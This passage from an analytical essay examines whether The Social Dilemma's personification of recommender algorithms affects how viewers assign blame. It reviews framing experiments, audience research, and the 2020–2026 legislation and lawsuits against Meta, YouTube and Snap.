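The company's share of the responsibility fell by about a fifth, as critics of personification fear, but the AI received only a tenth of the responsibility even when it was called Tony. The statistical evidence is also weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction, and the results for the AI and the company were barely significant (p = 0.04 and 0.045). Neither would have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 in a two-tailed test.

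The shares had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for Tony reduced somebody else's share. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7. They read about either an AI that gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines or one that censored important news. Giving the AI a height, a dog and a favorite movie raised its average fault rating from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's average rating also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04, but this could have been chance.

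Viewers of a film are more like the people in the second experiment because they can be angry with both the algorithm and Mark Zuckerberg, while a jury dividing damages is more like the people in the first. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, compares how they divide fault before and after the AI is removed as an option, to see what happens to the AI's share.

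### Changing only the wording

Agentive wording can present software as doing something even if the software has no name or hobby like Tony's. In an earlier experiment on ordinary accidents, people who read that a woman "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than people who read that "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor (2025) tried something similar with software in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*.

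The 122 participants, all students at the University of South Carolina, read about Dr. A.I., a program that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. In the story, several people went to the hospital and one died. One version said Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other said the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. and emphasized that a company had created and designed the program.

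On a scale from 1 to 100, the students' average rating of the AI's responsibility was 49.9 with the agentive wording and 49.1 without it. The company's average was 72.1 with it and 69.3 without. The researchers found an effect only when they took into account how much experience the students said they had with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible after reading the agentive version, while those with more experience did not. The same kind of analysis indicated that agentive wording reduced ratings of the company's responsibility, although the company's simple average was slightly higher with that wording. These findings need replication because they depend so much on the analysis used.

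Petersen and Almor's explanation resembles Dennett's account of the intentional stance. People who can't picture how a system works find it useful to imagine an agent, so they are more likely to accept one when a text describes it that way. Research on robots gives this some support. Factory workers thought a robot more human-like after reading that "Paul" waits patiently during the lunch break, but a later study of technology students found no such effect. If the explanation is right, the control room would most influence the viewers who knew least about feeds, who were also the film's main intended audience.

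Petersen's doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), found that agentive wording can increase the responsibility people assign to an AI for good outcomes as well as bad ones. But a Vanderbilt University thesis, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, found that framing alone had no significant effect on responsibility or trust.

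### Tests with recommenders

The most direct test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). In the part about recommenders, 381 Americans read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. For 191 of them, the researchers had edited the text to make recommenders sound more human-like, calling them "smart engines" that influence what people buy and watch. The other 190 read about "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to influence people. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading, including ranking the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for a harm.

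The researchers compared the two groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, so they can support a finding of no effect. On 10 of 13 measures, the evidence favored no meaningful difference between the two versions. These included how responsible readers held developers and the AI, and how much they feared losing control to machines. The other three were inconclusive. Naming companies in the text, as critics of personification would recommend, did not make readers hold developers more responsible.

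Participants' opinions about AI could change. Another 97 people read alarming articles about AI, and afterwards thought worse of its effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, but the responsibility they assigned to users and developers hardly changed. Blame may be difficult to shift in one sitting, or a ranking of three parties may be too crude a measure, since a reader could become much angrier with the AI and still rank it second. At least one blame question was also about a restaurant's chatbot, and readers may not have applied what they had learned about recommenders to it.

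The human-like version was also mild. It called the program a "smart engine", which is much less human-like than an algorithm played by Vincent Kartheiser that laughs at a question about a boy's welfare.

In an earlier study of trust, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary products, with one of each pair described in human-like terms. Overall, people chose the human-like description about 51% of the time, but the pair of recommenders was one of the exceptions. In the first round, which used words suggesting thought, people chose the human-like recommender 57% of the time. In the second, which used words suggesting action, they chose it 54% of the time when considering which product they would trust for themselves and 51% when considering which would work better for its users. Neither second-round result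 was statistically significant.

With eight pairs of products, an exception or two could easily be chance. If the result for recommenders is real, it runs against the purpose of the control room, because these descriptions made people trust the software more. A friendly character such as Yesss in *Ralph Breaks the Internet* might also increase trust, while a sinister one could reduce it, so the important choice for a filmmaker may be which kind of character to create.

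### Whether stories and faces help people learn

The filmmakers' side has better evidence, though it comes from research on learning in general. Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, combined 150 comparisons between stories and essays, involving more than 33,000 people. People understood and remembered stories better than essays by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If test scores follow a bell curve, the typical story reader did better than about 71% of essay readers.

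Most of these experiments compared stories and essays on different subjects, and a story about a friendship may be easier to remember than an essay about rocks because of its subject. In the eight studies that tried to match the content, the average advantage for stories was about the same, at 0.57, but the margin of error included zero. Only four studies tested people after a delay. Mar and colleagues also found signs that studies favoring stories were more likely to be published.

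Other researchers have added faces to lessons. *Benefits of Affective Pedagogical Agents in Multimedia Instruction* describes an experiment with two versions of a lesson on how immunization works. One had warm colors, round shapes and eyes on its main elements, and the other had gray rectangles. Students who saw the first version understood the lesson better and applied it more successfully to new problems. In *Anthropomorphism in Decorative Pictures*, Schneider, Nebel and colleagues found that human faces in the pictures and personalized labels each improved learning among 81 university students. According to *More Attractive or More Interactive?*, a meta-analysis of lessons with faces and pleasant colors found gains of 0.39 standard deviations in remembering the material and 0.32 in understanding it.

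These gains are respectable, but the faces had a different role from Kartheiser's. Eyes don't change how a cell behaves, so a student who ignores them learns the same biology. The control-room scenes explain the algorithm through the men's decisions, so a viewer who ignores their thoughts and feelings is left with very little explanation.

Mar and colleagues point out that readers fill gaps in a story from their knowledge of people, which makes stories easy to follow. If a character's friends hold a party without inviting him, the author doesn't need to explain that he is hurt. Viewers of *The Social Dilemma* can understand the three men who represent the ranking software just as easily, by guessing at their motives, but the software itself has no motives. So viewers could remember the control room well and still be wrong about how a feed works. None of these experiments taught people about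 recommenders, so they can't show how often that happens.

### From a paragraph to a film

The blame experiments mostly used descriptions that take a minute or two to read. *The Social Dilemma* lasts 94 minutes and returns to the three men repeatedly, which could make a small effect larger. The film could also weaken the effect, because it gives viewers a business model and several real companies to blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, concludes that researchers still need controlled and long-term studies to learn how much human-like framing matters and whether its influence lasts.

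An actor playing an algorithm might affect blame more than a human-like phrase does. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. In another, people gave a robot more of the blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had made no difference to the outcome. But those robots actually took part in the task, whereas film viewers know that an actor is only representing an algorithm. The robot results would carry over only if viewers reacted to the performance despite knowing this.

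Dividing the algorithm into three characters probably wouldn't leave each with only a little blame, because all three of Kartheiser's characters take actions. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), researchers split an AI system into a language model and a part that takes actions, and people judged the part that takes actions to be more of a cause.

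The film's interviews may correct the image its characters create, but the evidence is indirect. Readers of Joo's story about Tony learned what the company, the programmer and the management team had each done, and the company's share of the blame still fell. Justin Rosenstein goes further in the film by saying that "an AI" is just a metaphor, which tells viewers not to take the characters literally. Petersen and Almor's results suggest that knowledge of AI can protect people from misleading wording, but their more experienced students already had this knowledge when they read the story. Viewers of the film hear Rosenstein only after meeting the three men.

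### The missing experiment

There is no direct test of the control room, meaning an experiment that randomly assigns people to watch the film with or without the three men. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit adults who had never seen *The Social Dilemma* and show them one of four versions, all with the same facts and about the same length:

- the film as released
- the film with the control room replaced by an animation of posts, weights and scores
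- the film with an added executive who sets the three men's targets
- the interviews alone

The second version would keep Ben and his family, so that comparing it with the original would test the effect of the characters rather than the story. The researchers would need about 390 people for each version, or 1,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. They should recruit more than that, because some people would drop out before a second test a month later.

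Participants would rate the responsibility of the software, its designers, the executives and the users separately, then divide 100% of the responsibility among them, because Joo's results differed between the two methods. The test of understanding should include questions that viewers would get wrong if they imagined the software as a schemer. For example, it could ask whether the software would act differently if it could tell that Ben was miserable but his clicks stayed the same, or whether lowering the weight on comments would change what he sees even if he behaved as before.

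Ideally, the experiment would also let people stop watching whenever they liked. The filmmakers' case depends partly on the claim that interviews alone would lose the audience, which couldn't be tested if everyone were paid to stay to the end. If viewers of the original stayed longer and remembered more, but more of them believed that the software knew it was hurting Ben, then the filmmakers and Raicu would both be right.

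## What the film changed among viewers, lawmakers and juries, 2020 to 2026

Without such an experiment, the evidence on whether the public needed the film's control room scenes is indirect: what people knew before *The Social Dilemma* reached Netflix in September 2020, what viewers reported afterwards, and what lawmakers and courts have done since.

### What people already knew

In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published a study of 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom did not know that software filtered their feeds. The researchers showed them which of their friends' posts Facebook had left out, and many were surprised and angry. Some had already noticed that they rarely saw a particular friend's posts, but thought the friend had decided to exclude them, when the cause was Facebook's ranking formula. When the researchers followed up two to six months later, most participants were about as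 satisfied with their feeds as before.

Larger surveys asked people to judge their own understanding. In 2018, the Pew Research Center found that 53% of American adults who used Facebook said they did not understand why their feed included some posts and not others. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarizes a Norwegian survey in which 41% of respondents reported no awareness of algorithms and another 21% low awareness. The more aware respondents had stronger opinions about recommendations, some of them favorable.

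*Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020), published a month before the film's release, found that its participants were fairly aware of YouTube's recommender but unsure how it worked. It also mentions the Drug Dealer, a persona that other researchers had found in the way video creators talked about the algorithm, whose aim was to keep viewers addicted. At least a few people had therefore imagined a character like Kartheiser's before they could have seen the film.

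People knew more about the harm than about the mechanism. In July 2020, Pew found that 64% of American adults thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country. A few months earlier, about four in ten radio listeners surveyed by the consultancy Jacobs Media were skeptical of social media's impact. Most Americans already believed there was harm, so the claim that the public could not have grasped it without a character is too strong. They may, however, have blamed false news or rude strangers rather than ranking.

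The Swaddle's *The Social Dilemma Told Us What We Already Knew* suggests a weaker version of the claim. It notes that headlines had reported the film's main points for years, and argues that the film still shocked people because it "put a mirror in front of us". Viewers knew the facts but had not applied them to themselves. A character could help them do that, but the most useful one would be Ben, who is a user, rather than the three men.

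Understanding of recommender algorithms remained uneven after the film. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was supposed to influence their recommendations. Teenagers may be better informed. In *Adolescents' perceptions of using likes, comments, and other reactions*, a 12-year-old explained that liking something brings more of it, and a 13-year-old said that liking good posts helps keep bad ones away. The 27 adolescents in *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* often attributed repeated posts to the algorithm.

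These groups are too different from Eslami's 40 adults to show how much awareness has grown. If it has grown, TikTok is at least as likely a cause as the film. A Facebook user in 2015 could believe the feed was everything friends had posted, but TikTok users see videos from strangers and can tell that something is choosing them.

### What viewers reported

Netflix counted 38 million households as viewers in the first month, but at the time it included any household that watched at least two minutes, so the figure doesn't show how many people got as far as Ben's arrest. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action*, the film had reached at least 100 million people in 190 countries by 2025.

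The film also went into schools. Journeys in Film, which collects teaching resources, lists free educational screenings and materials for students from middle school to college. The materials include extra interview clips and a guide for debating what to do about the social media companies' business model.

There is little evidence about what audiences learned. UCLA's Center for Scholars and Storytellers surveyed students who had watched The Social Dilemma, and the film's own team reported the results in a 2021 impact summary for its supporters. After watching, 55% talked to friends or family about the film, and 52% said it had changed their perspective on social media and search technologies. The summary gives no sample size and no comparison with students who hadn't watched. The 52% could include both students who now understand proxies and students who now believe that somebody is watching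 them through the phone.

*The social media negative effects reception analysis in The Social Dilemma film* describes in-depth interviews with seven students at an Indonesian high school. It used Stuart Hall's theory that audiences may accept, adapt or reject the meaning that the makers intended. Such interviews can show how one student understood a scene, but not how common that understanding is. Neither study compared viewers who saw the acted scenes with viewers who saw only the film's interviews, so Raicu's suspicion that some people never realized the three men were AIs remains untested.

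Viewers who say a film changed them may still behave much as they did before. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* reports randomized experiments with a documentary about animal products. In one, people who had just watched it were much more likely to say they would eat less meat. In another, with similar participants, it had little or no effect on what people reported eating 12 days later. Deleting an app takes less effort than changing a diet, but people can also easily reinstall the app.

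Researchers have also alarmed people about software without using a character. For *Impressively Scary* (2025), they showed 21 people what real machine-learning models inside Instagram and TikTok were doing. Participants found the models creepy, confusing and overwhelming, and eight later reported a lasting change in behavior. This counts against the idea that only a villain can disturb people enough to make them act. But participants were reacting partly to learning that the camera could analyze them, a more personal surprise than a ranking formula. Researchers also can't give this kind of demonstration to 38 million households.

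### Hearings and "addictive feeds"

Congress took an interest in persuasive design before *The Social Dilemma* came out. In June 2019, Tristan Harris testified at a Senate hearing about how platforms optimize for engagement, and the film uses footage of the hearing. A month later, Senator Josh Hawley introduced an unsuccessful bill to ban infinite scroll, which endlessly adds posts to a feed, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

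After the release, politicians recommended the film to one another and to social media executives. At a hearing in the fall of 2020, Senator Lindsey Graham encouraged Mark Zuckerberg and Jack Dorsey to see it. According to the team's summary, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi took part in a screening for Democrats in March 2021 and asked all committee staff to watch the film before a hearing. The team also says that members of both parties used its recommended questions and statistics. Harris testified in the Senate again that April, at a hearing on algorithms, alongside representatives of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The film had made him much better known, but senators had already invited him to testify in 2019, before its release.

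Some state lawmakers later wrote bills. Kerry Donovan, a Colorado state senator, watched the film, talked to its team and introduced a bill in February 2021 that called only for a study of how the state might hold social media companies liable. This is one of the clearest cases of the film's influence, though it rests on the team's account.

In 2024, New York and California enacted laws that generally require companies to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed". With some exceptions, the laws define this as a feed that uses information about the user or the user's device to select or order users' posts.

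This definition doesn't require anyone to prove a motive, whether the software's or its makers', or to show that the feed is addictive. It would cover a stream of bread recipes that software chose from a girl's past clicks, but not a list of the country's most enraging posts that was identical for every user. Lawmakers chose to ask how a feed uses data, which is easier to establish than motive, and accepted that this test would sometimes miss the harm.

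### Results with other causes

The Center for Humane Technology, which Harris co-founded, worked with the director, Jeff Orlowski, from 2018. It credits the film with laying the cultural groundwork for lawsuits against Meta and says state attorneys general cited the film as a catalyst. The film team's summary also lists changes in share prices, polls and company policy alongside the release. Both groups have an interest in showing that the film worked, and most of these changes have other plausible causes.

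| Change that supporters connect with the film | What else was happening |
|---|---|
| Facebook's shares fell 8.8% over the weeks after the release | Technology shares in general fell that September |
| Support for more government regulation of social media companies rose from 53% to 63% between July and December 2020 | The United States held a presidential election, and false claims about it spread online |
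| Facebook paused recommendations of political groups on October 30, 2020 | The election was four days away, and many organizations were pressing Facebook to act |
| The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 | Its public consultation on the law had ended the day before the Netflix release |
| Dozens of state attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 | A group of them had announced an investigation in November 2021, soon after Frances Haugen's leak |

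The polling change is too large for the film to have caused by itself. Ten percentage points is about 26 million American adults. A little over a third of Netflix's subscribers lived in the United States and Canada, so if viewing was spread evenly, about 14 million of the 38 million households that watched were there. Even if two adults watched in each household, nearly all of those viewers would have had to change their minds.

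The film's effect on the attorneys general is harder to judge. Its team planned to open a workshop for 40 of them with a screening in August 2021, a month before *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing from Haugen's documents. The film may well have made some of them more receptive to what she revealed. But unlike Vincent Kartheiser's performance, the documents gave the states evidence of Meta's conduct that they could use in court.

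### The Los Angeles verdict

By 2026, individuals, school districts and governments had filed thousands of lawsuits against social media companies. The first individual case to reach a jury was in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman named Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health struggles. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

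On March 25, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). A campaigner in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children is over".

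The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July. YouTube soon appealed too, ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

Kaley's lawyers blamed the companies for design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A claim that a particular video harmed somebody would probably run into that protection, so the lawyers concentrated on how the apps deliver videos. The defendants objected repeatedly during the five-week trial when questions came close to the content of the videos.

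Ben would therefore find it difficult to sue over most of what happens to him, because other people made the Extreme Center's videos. His lawyers would have more success with the notification about Ana or the ellipsis that keeps him waiting for Rebecca's reply. The company designed both, and they have less to do with ranking than the other parts of the control room.

Negligence also suits this kind of harm better than the idea of a villain does. It means failing to take reasonable care, so a jury can hold a company responsible without finding that anyone wanted a child to suffer or deciding whether the algorithm had a goal.

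A California jury can award punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, but the state's legal definition of malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. Growth shows a similar disregard in the film when it asks whether the feed is good for Ben, chuckles and moves on. However inaccurate the scene is about software, the Los Angeles jury evidently thought two companies had acted in much the same way. Nothing suggests that jurors got this idea from the film, and they had just heard five weeks of evidence.

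### The settlements

In August, a federal trial of Meta began in Oakland. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were trying to prove that the company had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep young users hooked. Days earlier, an appeals court had ruled that Section 230 could be a defense against liability but did not make Meta immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

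This case focused more directly on the recommender. According to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026), the states blamed infinite scroll, push notifications and recommendation algorithms, which they said Meta had built to maximize how long children stayed on its platforms. The states treated the algorithm as something a company made for a purpose, much as the film's interviewees do when they talk about the business model.

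Larry Magid, an online safety advocate who advises Meta, used to compare social media to chocolate, which is pleasant but easy to overdo. In an interview with Sataua (2026) for *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, he said recommendation algorithms had spoiled the comparison because they "change the whole nature of it". He likened infinite scroll and autoplay to a grocery store that automatically delivers more chocolate whenever the supply runs low. This comparison doesn't require anyone at the store to intend harm. Magid had also tried a chronological feed on Facebook, but he found it boring and went back to the algorithm.

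Meta settled on August 26, before the trial produced a verdict. The agreements with nearly every state and territory are worth up to $18 billion, a little over 1% of the $1.4 trillion Meta said it could theoretically have owed in penalties. Kovac (2026), in *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, reports that users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. By itself, this limits how much of the feed a teenager sees but doesn't change what the formula rewards, so the three men in the film would still choose Ben's videos.

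The second Los Angeles trial got only as far as jury selection. The plaintiffs were a 16-year-old from Illinois, S.J., and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, K.D.B. Both said they had started watching YouTube as early as age 3 and using the other apps at around 9. They blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits, and CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* (2026) adds Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages. A streak works because neither friend wants to break it, and it involves no prediction about the user.

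TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both plaintiffs, and Meta settled with S.J. shortly before the trial. Jury selection began on October 28. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reported Meta's settlement with K.D.B. two days later. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on November 2 that Snap had settled with both plaintiffs.

Meta also lost two cases in New Mexico in 2026 that are easy to confuse with these. In March, a jury there found that its platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and the penalty was $375 million. In October, a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta for misleading Facebook users about their privacy and about how it handled hate speech, not for addictive design.

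A company may settle because it fears losing, or only because a trial would cost more. The companies settled, so no second Los Angeles jury had to decide how much of the harm came from the recommender and how much from infinite scroll.
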